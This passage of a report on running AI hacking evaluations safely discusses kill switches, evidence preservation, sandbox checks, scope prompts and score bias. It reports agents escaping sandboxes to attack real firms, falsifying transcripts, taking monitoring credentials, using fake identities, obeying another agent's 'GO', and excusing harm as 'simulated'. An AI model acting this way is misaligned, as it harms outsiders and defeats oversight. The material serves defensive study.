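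The calculation changes when one alert stops a whole evaluation, because *C* then covers thousands of runs. A tester could instead pause the flagged run and cut the others off from everything except the model until someone has investigated. This protects outsiders almost as well as stopping every run, if the network controls are working.

Lu makes an exception for escapes that are still harmless. If an agent breaks out of an inner sandbox but remains inside a second one, the evaluator may want to see whether it looks for another way out or recruits other agents. Lu would end such a run as soon as it could affect real people or systems, exceeds the agreed limits, or can no longer be monitored properly. The exception seems reasonable for a sealed environment with no internet connection, but it would have been a poor justification for OpenAI's advice on 27 June, because the responders already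 knew that agents were using the package service to reach other parts of the network.

### Who gives the order

OpenAI is writing down who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this was unclear before. Anyone on duty should be able to stop a run without permission, because the loss from a mistaken stop is fairly predictable. A mistaken restart can harm people outside the company, as it did in July, so restarting should require approval from someone who has seen evidence of the cause and is not responsible for delivering the test results.

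When an outside firm tests a model, the ability to stop a run is split between that firm and the developer. The developer can cut off access to the model so that the agent cannot choose its next action, but programs the agent has already started on the firm's machines will continue. The firm can disconnect those machines but may not know about related runs elsewhere. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the two organisations agree in advance on a procedure for pausing, notifying, containing and preserving evidence, and on who is responsible for each part. In a talk, Robert Saul, who manages incident response for customers of Amazon's cloud service, similarly advised teams to list every machine identity and access key beforehand, and to prepare a decision tree showing what they can isolate and the consequences of doing nothing (Saul, 2026).

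An order to stop should go to the infrastructure rather than to the agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter or get around. It also describes an agent that obeyed when a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's and told it to shut down. The agent deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges.

OpenAI's agents had the same weakness with orders to continue. One agent hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code. Requests to pause worked less well, and a different agent complained on the board that others had ignored them.

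### Preserving the evidence

Clean-up destroys evidence, so responders should first cut off access, then copy what is there, and only then delete it. A paused virtual machine is especially useful because it also preserves memory, which is lost when the machine shuts down.

Preserved files helped OpenAI discover who its victim was. The Hugging Face credentials that linked the two incidents were in the account at "Organization 1", and OpenAI arranged to preserve the agents' files there as well as remove them. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server. If responders had deleted the files without preserving them, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

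The records also have to be out of the agents' reach. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts and obtained credentials for the company's own monitoring sensors. At AISI, Mythos 5 rewrote parts of the public history of its code submission and used a second fake identity to vouch for its innocent explanation. Investigators who relied only on the GitHub page would have seen the edited version.

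Lu's solution is a one-way channel through which the monitor collects records and sends them to storage that no agent can read or change. Agents that help run the evaluation should have no access either. The shutdown controller's list of tasks needs the same protection, because an agent that can delete an entry from it can escape the shutdown. The security training organisation SANS asks companies whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their software, or could only report finding no evidence of tampering. Evaluators could usefully ask the same about their logs.

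### Telling the people affected

Once a run has reached an outside system, notifying that system's owner is part of stopping it. OpenAI could not remove a control program from Hugging Face's machines or cancel Hugging Face users' passwords, but Hugging Face could, and it had largely done both before it knew where the attack came from.

The two companies nearly found the connection sooner. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attackers had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's own agents might be responsible. Poor detection, rather than secrecy, caused the delay. OpenAI was quicker to warn JFrog, the maker of the package software. It reported the flaw from the June attack on 6 July, the day after it opened its investigation, although agents soon found other flaws.

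AISI notified GitHub before it published its report on 4 August. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, GitHub suspended the account the agent had created, helped remove the material the agent had left behind and notified the affected users. Some of that material was still dangerous. Chaos Labs reports that malicious package data from the agent's repositories had run in at least 53 of GitHub's automated update containers, which are designed to handle untrusted code, and AISI found no harm from it.

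A tester should notify the owner of an affected system without waiting for a full explanation, because the owner can act on the time of the intrusion, the accounts and addresses the agent used, the credentials it saw and the files it left. A named contact who can answer questions also helps. SANS advises companies to decide in advance whom to call, what to request and what they would owe their own customers if a supplier's internal test broke into their systems.

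### Has anyone rehearsed this?

No developer or testing institute appears to have published a drill in which it stopped a spreading run, or a measurement of how long its kill switch takes to work. AISI's hour and OpenAI's timeline come from real emergencies. Lu cites joint guidance from three US agencies on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, but this is advice rather than evidence from a test.

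The available measurements cover narrower problems. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) examined whether agent frameworks, the software that connects models to tools, enforce their own stop controls, and built a gate to repair the gaps. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports NVIDIA's claim that its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of it trying to leave its boundary. That claim covers isolating one agent, but not finding its other accounts or reaching a stranger's server, which took up most of the time in July.

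A useful drill would take fairly little effort. One team could write a harmless program that spreads as an agent might, by starting a second process, scheduling a job for the next day, creating a spare login and leaving a file on an outside account that the tester owns. The team would then trigger an alert at an unannounced time, preferably on a weekend, and record when each of these stopped working. The real stop time is when the last one stops. If responders miss the scheduled job, it will run the next day, and the tester will learn of the gap without any harm being done.

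## What should be checked before a run, and who is responsible?

Checks before a run can prevent some containment failures, usually with less effort than a drill that rehearses the response to them. The 2026 incidents point to four checks: testing that the environment is sealed, confirming that an agent can finish the task within scope, making sure that fictional targets do not share names with real ones, and writing the scope into the prompt as an instruction.

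### Testing the seal

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the sandbox's configuration before every evaluation. The seven open-connection cases are good evidence that this check is worthwhile. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the firm had not configured the isolation controls for those tests (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026). He said Irregular fixed this the same day, presumably the day it found out.

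The most direct test is to try to connect from inside the sandbox to an outside server that the tester owns. The tester has to repeat this from every machine the agent could take over, using every credential in the scenario. Anthropic's research model got online by routing its traffic through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had internet access. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found the same path. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials it had found inside the task, and was on the internet by about its thirtieth action. A test from the agent's own machine might have missed the route out in all three cases.

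A failed connection attempt doesn't prove that the connection is blocked, because a mistake in the test, such as a mistyped address, would also make it fail. Testers can rule this out by running the same test on a copy of the environment with the connection deliberately left open, where it should succeed.

### Can the agent finish the task within scope?

Agents that cannot make progress on a task often look for another way to complete it. The best evidence comes from ExploitGym, where 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

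That does not prove that impossible tasks caused the trouble. ExploitGym warned that some tasks might be impossible, but others among the 198 may only be very hard. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, and they presumably work longest on hard tasks. Removing the impossible tasks would help, but a hard task with a valid solution could still lead an agent to go out of bounds.

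Three of Anthropic's four incidents fit the same pattern. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the run was still going. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. Claude Opus 4.7 worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. In the fourth incident, which involved Mythos 5, Anthropic is unsure whether the challenge's designers intended the solution to be publishing a package. A written solution kept with the task would have settled that.

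To confirm that a task is solvable, testers can have a person or a script carry out the known solution in the finished environment. They should not rely on a model to do this, because a test of the newest models needs some tasks that no earlier model could solve. They should also confirm that the target will stay up throughout the longest run. Broken tasks seem to be common. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults including broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities to cheat.

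In Anthropic's simulated tasks with no solution inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this. Newer models may therefore be less likely to try to cross the boundary when a task is broken, but the rates vary too much between models for a tester to rely on that.

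Some faults will get through the checks, so an agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that if a fault made the task impossible, the model could end it without penalty by using a command and giving a valid reason. When the replay started at the point where the model found that its target was down, it gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started later, with the model already reasoning about whether it was on the real internet, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time.

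Opus 4.6 had an abort command, but it did not work. The model tried to abort when it lost its target and tried seven more times later in the run. The fault was in Anthropic's evaluation software, not in Irregular's environment. Testing the abort command takes a minute and should be on the same checklist as testing that the environment is sealed.

### Checking the names

In the Opus 4.7 incident, the real company that the model attacked had nearly the same name as the fictional one. The model gave this as a reason for thinking that the company was part of the exercise, which made the attack look permitted. When Anthropic asked it during replays what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers and 27% to something built for the exercise, but still gave 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

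Irregular's own check missed the company's little-known web address, but a lookup in the register of web addresses works even for obscure sites. Checking only for an exact match is too narrow, though. Irregular reports that in one case a model went to a different site with a somewhat similar name and found publicly posted credentials there.

New addresses appear all the time, so Irregular plans to recheck its names before each run. Testers could avoid most of this work by using endings that internet standards reserve for testing and examples, such as ".test", because nobody can register a public site under them. Addresses with these endings look less realistic, but the target in a capture-the-flag challenge is already openly fictional.

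For software packages, the tester needs to check the opposite, that the name is already registered. The package in the Mythos 5 incident was dangerous because nobody had registered its name on PyPI, so the model could claim it. If a scenario mentions a package that does not exist, the tester can register the name with a harmless placeholder before the run, or change the scenario.

### Instructions instead of claims

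Anthropic's four prompts contained a false claim about internet access and set no scope. Anthropic now wants every prompt to name the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and to phrase the limits as instructions. If containment fails, the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat whatever it reaches as simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

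Anthropic's replays measured what happens when a model learns that it lacks permission, though they did not compare those two sentences directly. Anthropic restarted the Opus 4.7 run from around the time the model found the real company, and changed one thing at a time.

| What Anthropic added | Replays with any action against the real site | Replays with changes to the site, scans or attempts to bypass its login |
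|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice in the site's output that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Only refusing permission made much difference. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays of each version. If so, a version with zero attacks could still have a true attack rate of up to about 6%.

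Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It gave up uploading its package by the original route only when a message stated outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

A reminder of the scope also worked on Mythos 5, but only briefly. When the reminder was the last thing it read, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. It stopped in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

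These runs lasted up to about 2,000 actions, so an instruction in the opening prompt could be far back in the context by the time it matters. The replays may exaggerate the problem, because they began when the model was already pursuing a harmful plan, and a rule at the start might have prevented it from forming one. Still, repeating the scope throughout the run would take little effort, because the software that passes the agent the results of its actions could attach the rule to each one.

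The largest reported effect is OpenAI's preliminary finding that attacks on out-of-scope systems fell to less than 1% of the baseline. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result does not isolate the effect of the wording. OpenAI also says the rate "can" fall this far, which sounds more like the best result than the average. The baseline used the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models, so testers who already use detailed prompts should expect a smaller improvement.

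### Why an instruction is not a barrier

An instruction works only if the agent remembers it, interprets it as intended and chooses to obey, but a firewall blocks a connection regardless. In Anthropic's simulated copy of the package incident, the prompts stated a scope and the only solution lay outside it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. In a related test, models justified getting around explicit prohibitions, for example by reasoning that publishing a package to a registry was not really attacking the registry.

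The 80% figure is probably higher than a tester would see in practice, because the program running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But even a very effective instruction leaves some risk when there are many agents. If better instructions had kept 99% of the roughly 700 agents out of the attack on Hugging Face, about seven would still have joined. One agent that finds a way out can also share it with the rest.

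An instruction could also hide a containment problem. If an agent obeys a rule against using the internet, an open connection can go unnoticed for thousands of runs, until a less obedient model uses it. Testers should therefore check separately that the environment is closed, and never treat an agent's good behaviour as evidence that it is.

### Who does which check?

When a developer hires an outside firm, neither of them controls the whole test.

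| Check | Best placed to do it | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is sealed | The firm that runs it, with the results sent to the developer | Irregular had not configured the isolation |
| The task has a solution within scope | Whoever designed the task | ExploitGym may have included impossible tasks |
| The target stays up | The firm that runs the environment | The research model's target shut down after 24 hours |
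| The abort command works | Whoever supplies the agent's software | Anthropic's command failed |
| Names do not match real ones | Whoever wrote the scenario | Irregular missed a real web address |
| The prompt sets out the scope | Both, in writing | Anthropic's four prompts stated no scope |

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, while Lahav describes a configuration mistake. Both accounts could be true if Irregular did not realise that the environment was supposed to be sealed, but neither company has published enough detail to establish this. Irregular now plans to document each challenge's set-up and assumptions and agree them with the customer. That would help, but both companies could still be wrong about the network, so a developer should ask for the results of the connection test as well as a description of the settings.

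Anthropic asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its list of practices. These include the sealed sandbox, escape test and live monitoring described earlier, and the checks on solvability and scope. Partners must also keep the model's API keys outside the environment. The practices apply in full wherever a partner uses its own agents, software or sandboxes for hacking tests, but not to customers who use models with the safeguards on. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally, and it has resumed external tests under them.

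The list does not include a check on names, although a name clash contributed to one of the incidents that prompted it. It also does not specify who confirms that a partner has complied, or require a partner to warn its other customers about a fault. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic found its first incidents on 24 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar one on 29 July. Each developer could see only its own runs, so only Irregular could have seen that several customers had the same problem.

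Time is also short. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation with thousands of runs, and Lahav cited time pressure when explaining the mistake. Testing the seal for an hour would use about 2% of that time. The escape test would take much longer because Anthropic wants partners to do it "at length". Developers set the release dates that create these deadlines, so they share responsibility for leaving enough time.

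### Irregular's review and its critics

Irregular published its own review in August. It says it disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed the logs and made sure the affected parties heard about it. It is expanding manual review of what models do and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

Security specialists criticized Irregular's review. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, who objected that a shared root cause does not make several intrusions a single incident. He also found that the review gives three different explanations for the name clash: somebody made a mistake, the real address was too obscure to find, and new addresses can appear after a test is designed. Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address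 only the last of these.

Woodward is right that the review leaves the cause unclear, but he criticises the remedy, rechecking, a little too harshly. Rechecking gives a tester another chance to find an address it missed, if the second search is better than the first. His complaint about verification is stronger, because the review gives no dates, does not identify who is responsible for the changes, and sets no criteria for outsiders to judge whether the changes worked.

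Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec criticised Irregular for describing the monitoring of test logs as an unsolved problem, because this was essentially the service it was selling. Irregular also argues that there is too much traffic for manual review to be enough, yet more manual review is one of its main remedies. These positions could be consistent, because people can check what an automated monitor flags, but Irregular does not explain how it will divide the work between the two.

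The review also gives no total number of incidents. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular had declined to say whether any customers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Google's case became public the following month. Meta has since given more detail about its own case, and EconoTimes reports that Meta's model accessed information and changed a website's database.

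Irregular promised a white paper on how to run such tests safely, including standards for internet access. In early November it was still preparing the paper and had not announced a publication date.

### Outside investigations and official guidance

In September, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets access to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial term is eight weeks, which the two can extend. If it began when Anthropic announced the agreement, it would have ended in early November. Eight weeks is far longer than the six days that METR and Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. The agreement should also allow METR to check Anthropic's explanation of the misunderstanding, but Irregular's staff and records may matter just as much,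 and Anthropic's description of the agreement does not mention them.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that critics say OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations and should use established security firms. However, OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a large security company, to validate its main findings. A research organisation such as METR is better equipped to explain why an agent acted as it did, while a security firm is better equipped to establish how far the agent got into a network.

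In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. (CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency.) *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The practices include notifying the government, and verifying and strengthening containment before restarting agents after an incident. The agencies also want both people and AI systems to test the controls before anyone relies on them, and Johnson reports that they recommend independent external auditors.

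The guidance's definition of an incident covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" limits on the task. An intrusion into a real company would therefore count even if the prompt never specified the scope, as in Anthropic's tests. This definition is useful because a tester could not avoid reporting an incident by writing a vague prompt.

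UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has since tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

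The US practices are not binding. Two days before the agencies released them, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

### What existing law requires

The Record reports that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. When its article came out in August, it was unclear whether any police force or regulator had opened an investigation. Martin had asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether law enforcement had contacted them or whether any victims were considering legal action, and none answered.

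Computer misuse laws are hard to apply to containment failures because they depend on what a person intended or knew. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act targets people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the person to know the access is unauthorised. A tester who believed the sandbox was sealed probably had neither the intention nor the knowledge required, and a court cannot convict the agent. A victim might have a better chance with a civil claim for negligence, especially if the test took place after the 2026 incidents made the danger well known.

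Data protection law could apply too, because Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of all the real company's users. Under the European Union's data protection regulation, an organisation responsible for personal data generally has to report a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of learning about it. The company that the agent attacked would normally have to make that report. If the company has not noticed the intrusion, the 72 hours may not start until the tester tells it.

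Neither kind of law sets out what a tester must check before a hacking test. For now, those requirements come mainly from private agreements, such as the one Anthropic asks its partners to accept.

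## How much do these measures distort the results?

Almost every measure that keeps an agent inside a test also changes the test. An agent with no internet access cannot look up a manual, and an agent that a monitor stops after three hours cannot complete a task that takes four. Such changes can reduce an evaluation's fidelity, which is how closely its result matches the ability or behaviour the tester wants to measure. The same control can barely affect fidelity in one evaluation and ruin it in another, depending on the evaluation's aim.

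### Ability and behaviour

Some evaluations measure the most a model can do, so testers remove anything that might hold it back, including cyber safeguards. Others observe how a model tends to behave, for example whether it will attack a stranger's website to finish a task. These work best when conditions resemble ordinary use.

AISI set up its July test to measure maximum ability, with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off, but the test also produced unexpected evidence about behaviour. AISI warns that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The test is strong evidence that agents can act this way without anyone asking them to, but weak evidence of how often they would in ordinary use.

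In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic made the exploits deliberately easy so that the test would measure willingness to attack rather than hacking skill. With difficult exploits, a model that refused to attack and a model that tried and failed could have got the same score. None of the eight ordinary Claude models Anthropic tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs.

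| Measure | Likely effect on a test of ability | Likely effect on a test of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Lowers the score if the task needs live information or tools | Removes the chance to misuse access; may make the setting look artificial |
| Virtual machines | Usually small | Usually small |
| A monitor that ends runs | Lowers the score if it stops legitimate work | Hides what the agent would have done next |
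| A stated scope | Rules out some solutions | Changes the behaviour itself |
| Decoys outside the scope | Small, unless the agent notices them | Small, unless the agent notices them |

Most of these entries are reasoned expectations rather than measurements.

### Does a hacking test need the internet?

AISI gave its agents internet access because it wanted conditions that "reflect what a capable human attacker could do". A real attacker can read documentation, download tools and look up recent flaws, so a model tested without internet access might seem less dangerous than it is. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI had already moved from public capture-the-flag challenges to its own cyber ranges because the challenges were too simple, lacked realism and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

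A tester can bring much of what an agent needs inside the sandbox, including copies of software packages, saved documentation and published descriptions of known flaws. It is hard to guess in advance what the agent will need, but the tester can do a few trial runs, log every failed request, add whatever was reasonable, and repeat until few requests fail. Saved copies still can't replace live services or people. An attacker might rent a server or trick an employee by email, and a tester who wants to measure those abilities has to simulate the server and the employee. Simulated people may be unconvincing, but it isn't acceptable to experiment on strangers instead.

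Internet access can also make a score too high. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the answers to their tasks, and an agent that finds an answer has not shown that it can solve the problem. AISI's July exercise was supposed to compare seven models on an old range and a new one, but some agents found accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online, so the agents didn't all start from the same position. We also can't tell from these runs how much internet access helped, because all 122 had it.

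### What a sealed test revealed

AISI's hardest hacking test so far had no internet access. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The agents had to gain administrator control of the research part of the network, and AISI did not tell them how.

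| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The successful agents did more than apply known techniques. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which describes agents forming hypotheses about the network's defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. Cutting off the internet may have helped to reveal the agents' ability to build tools, because they could not download the ones they needed.

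A sealed test can therefore still be very informative. Internet access could not have raised the success rate of the two Astra models, which solved the range in every completed run, though it might have made them faster. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Internet access might have helped it too, so comparing runs with and without access would be more informative for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the Astra models.

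OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking ability, the top tier of its own safety framework, and Thesis9 reports that AISI's results support that rating. An internet connection could only have made the models look more capable, so it would not have changed the rating. This suggests that testers can start with a sealed test, which would be enough for many evaluations. They can consider opening a connection only if the model scores just below a level that would change a decision.

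### How a set-up error complicates the result

The agents had an advantage that AISI did not intend. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router in the range let them pass off their own connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold.

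An attack from outside works if the agent gets a foothold (with probability *e*) and then takes over the network (with probability *m*), so its chance of success is *e* × *m*. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs suggest that *m* is at least 78% (at 95% confidence), but they provide very little information about *e*. The attack's chance of success is at most 50% if *e* is 50%, and at most 5% if *e* is 5%.

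Thesis9 quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model or a larger budget could improve them. This is reasonable for what the models can do once they are inside, but less convincing for an attack from outside, which the error made easier. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range, which should resolve this. A company that assumes breach can already use the result, since it wants to know what an intruder could do after getting in.

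The error also matters for containment. Security experts had reviewed the range's design, yet agents still had more access than anyone intended. The mistake gave them a route further into the range, but a similar one in a router at the outer edge could have let them out. Testing connections inside the range as well as at its boundary would therefore protect both the score and outsiders.

Virtual machines may distort most results very little, but they made the range less realistic in one respect. AISI switched off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well with nested virtualisation (running one virtual machine inside another). The size of the effect is difficult to estimate without repeating the test on hardware that supports the missing protections.

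The range also had automated security software but no people or AI systems responding to alerts. This may matter more than the missing Windows features. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, where the attacker has to avoid detection. AISI's test therefore left out evasion, which the model does much less well.

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with the model's 11 successes on AISI's hardened network. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's router error and missing protections made its target easier. Time may also explain part of the difference. The model's median successful run at AISI took 42.6 hours, while Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for a whole evaluation. If Irregular's runs were much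 shorter than AISI's, some may have ended before the model could succeed.

### How stopped runs bias a score

GPT-6 Astra made a twelfth attempt at Zero Energy, but an infrastructure fault cut it short. Counting that run as a failure gives a success rate of 92%, and leaving it out gives 100%. Leaving it out is fair because the fault was unrelated to what the agent was doing. Leaving out runs stopped by a monitor could bias the success rate, because a monitor stops runs in which the agent does something unusual, and these may be more or less likely than average to succeed.

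Suppose a tester does 100 runs. With no interference, 40 would succeed, but 8 of those would succeed only by leaving the scope. The true success rate within scope is therefore 32%. A monitor correctly stops those 8 runs, but it also stops 10 others by mistake, 4 of which would have succeeded. The tester is left with 82 completed runs and 28 successes.

| How the tester counts stopped runs | Calculation | Score |
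|---|---|---|
| All 18 as failures | 28 ÷ 100 | 28% |
| Leaves out all 18 | 28 ÷ 82 | 34% |
| The 8 real violations as failures; leaves out the 10 false alarms | 28 ÷ 90 | 31% |
| True rate within scope | 32 ÷ 100 | 32% |

Counting every stop as a failure makes the score too low because four of the stopped runs would have succeeded if the monitor had not wrongly stopped them. Leaving out every stop makes the score too high, mainly because it removes the eight runs that could not have succeeded within scope. The third method comes closest, but its score is still slightly low because the false alarms stopped runs that were more likely than average to succeed. That could easily happen in practice, since an agent that is making progress takes more actions that look dangerous.

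The tester should report the range from 28% to 34%, along with the number of stops, rather than choose whichever figure looks best. In this example the range includes the true rate, but that isn't guaranteed. If all 10 runs stopped by mistake would have succeeded, the true rate would be 38%. The range from 28% to 38% is therefore certain to include the true rate for these 100 runs, provided reviewers have correctly identified the false alarms. If they cannot tell which stops were mistaken, the upper limit rises to 46%.

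Pausing a run instead of ending it avoids most of this problem, because a run that resumes after a false alarm counts as usual. The tester should record the length of the pause so that the paused time isn't counted toward the agent's time limit.

Stopping runs can also distort comparisons between models. In AISI's July test, agents left the permitted bounds in 9 of 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 but only 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor had ended those runs and AISI had counted them as failures, Mythos 5's score could have fallen by up to 21 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by no more than 3. Mythos 5 might then have looked worse at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol only because its agents left the permitted bounds more often.

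Whether a success outside the scope should count depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Criminals won't stay within a scope, so a developer estimating how dangerous a model is may also want to know about the other 8 successes in the example. But an agent that steals the answer from a stranger's server has shown that it can attack that server, which may be much easier to break into than the intended target. The tester should report such cases separately instead of adding them to the main score.

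A very sensitive monitor can make a test of ability useless. Anthropic does not apply its cyber classifiers to hacking tests because the classifiers flag too much and a single flag ends the session. Nearly every model would score zero under those rules.

In a test of behaviour, ending a run at the first violation loses different information. The tester can still count the runs in which an agent broke a rule, but can't see how far it would have gone. If AISI had stopped its Mythos 5 agent as soon as it created a fake identity, nobody would have learned that it would later edit its public history to look harmless. That loss is worth accepting to protect real people. To study the later behaviour, a tester can resume the saved run in a sealed copy of the environment that simulates the outside world, though the agent may notice the change.

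### When an agent recognises a test

The usual worry is that a model will behave better if it recognises a test, or deliberately underperform to look less capable (sandbagging). Either would make a dangerous model look safer than it is. Anthropic's experience suggests that recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may decide that harmful actions are acceptable if nothing around it is real.

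Anthropic found signs of this in its simulated copy of the package incident, where another AI model, the auditor, played the part of the internet and the people on it. Anthropic measured how often, out of 150 runs, a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
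|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than several older models. The improvement looks large mainly because Mythos 5 did unusually badly. Anthropic is cautious about ranking the models this way because the results depend on how it built the auditor.

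The models' written reasoning also makes these figures harder to interpret. Before taking severely harmful actions, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 always said that their environment was simulated. Mythos 5 said so in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people involved were bots or actors.

For the newer models, the rate of harm is therefore the product of two others:

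chance of harm = chance of calling the setting simulated × chance of harm after doing so

A rate of 30% could come from a model that calls the setting simulated in 60% of runs and acts harmfully in half of those, or from one that calls it simulated in only a third of runs but acts harmfully in 90% of those. A simulation can at best estimate how often a model acts harmfully once it believes the setting is simulated. It cannot measure how often a model would mistake the real internet for a simulation, which is what matters for outsiders, because a model that calls a simulation simulated is right. The tested models also had good reason to be suspicious, since the messages that the auditor wrote for its simulated people sometimes read like the work of a language model. Anthropic reports that the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to conclude that they were in a simulation, and less likely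 to do serious harm when they did.

Anthropic also replayed its real incidents with different models, which gives another estimate. It restarted each transcript just before the harmful actions and checked whether the new model held back on its next turn. Opus 5 held back every time in the Mythos 5 incident, about half the time in the Opus 4.7 incident and almost never in the research model's incident. The result of testing Opus 5 on only one of these transcripts would therefore have depended heavily on which one was used.

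A replay preserves the evidence from the real internet, but it starts the model in the middle of another model's plan, and in this comparison it covered only one turn. A simulation lets the model make its own decisions from the start, but the model can recognise that the world is fake. Testers should take a high rate of harm seriously if both methods show it, but a low rate from one of them is not very reassuring.

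Training may explain part of this. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that this biases models towards concluding, when unsure, that they are in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that the setting was simulated. It once decided to pay for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox. The setting really was simulated in those episodes, so a developer who looked only at the consequences would have seen no harm.

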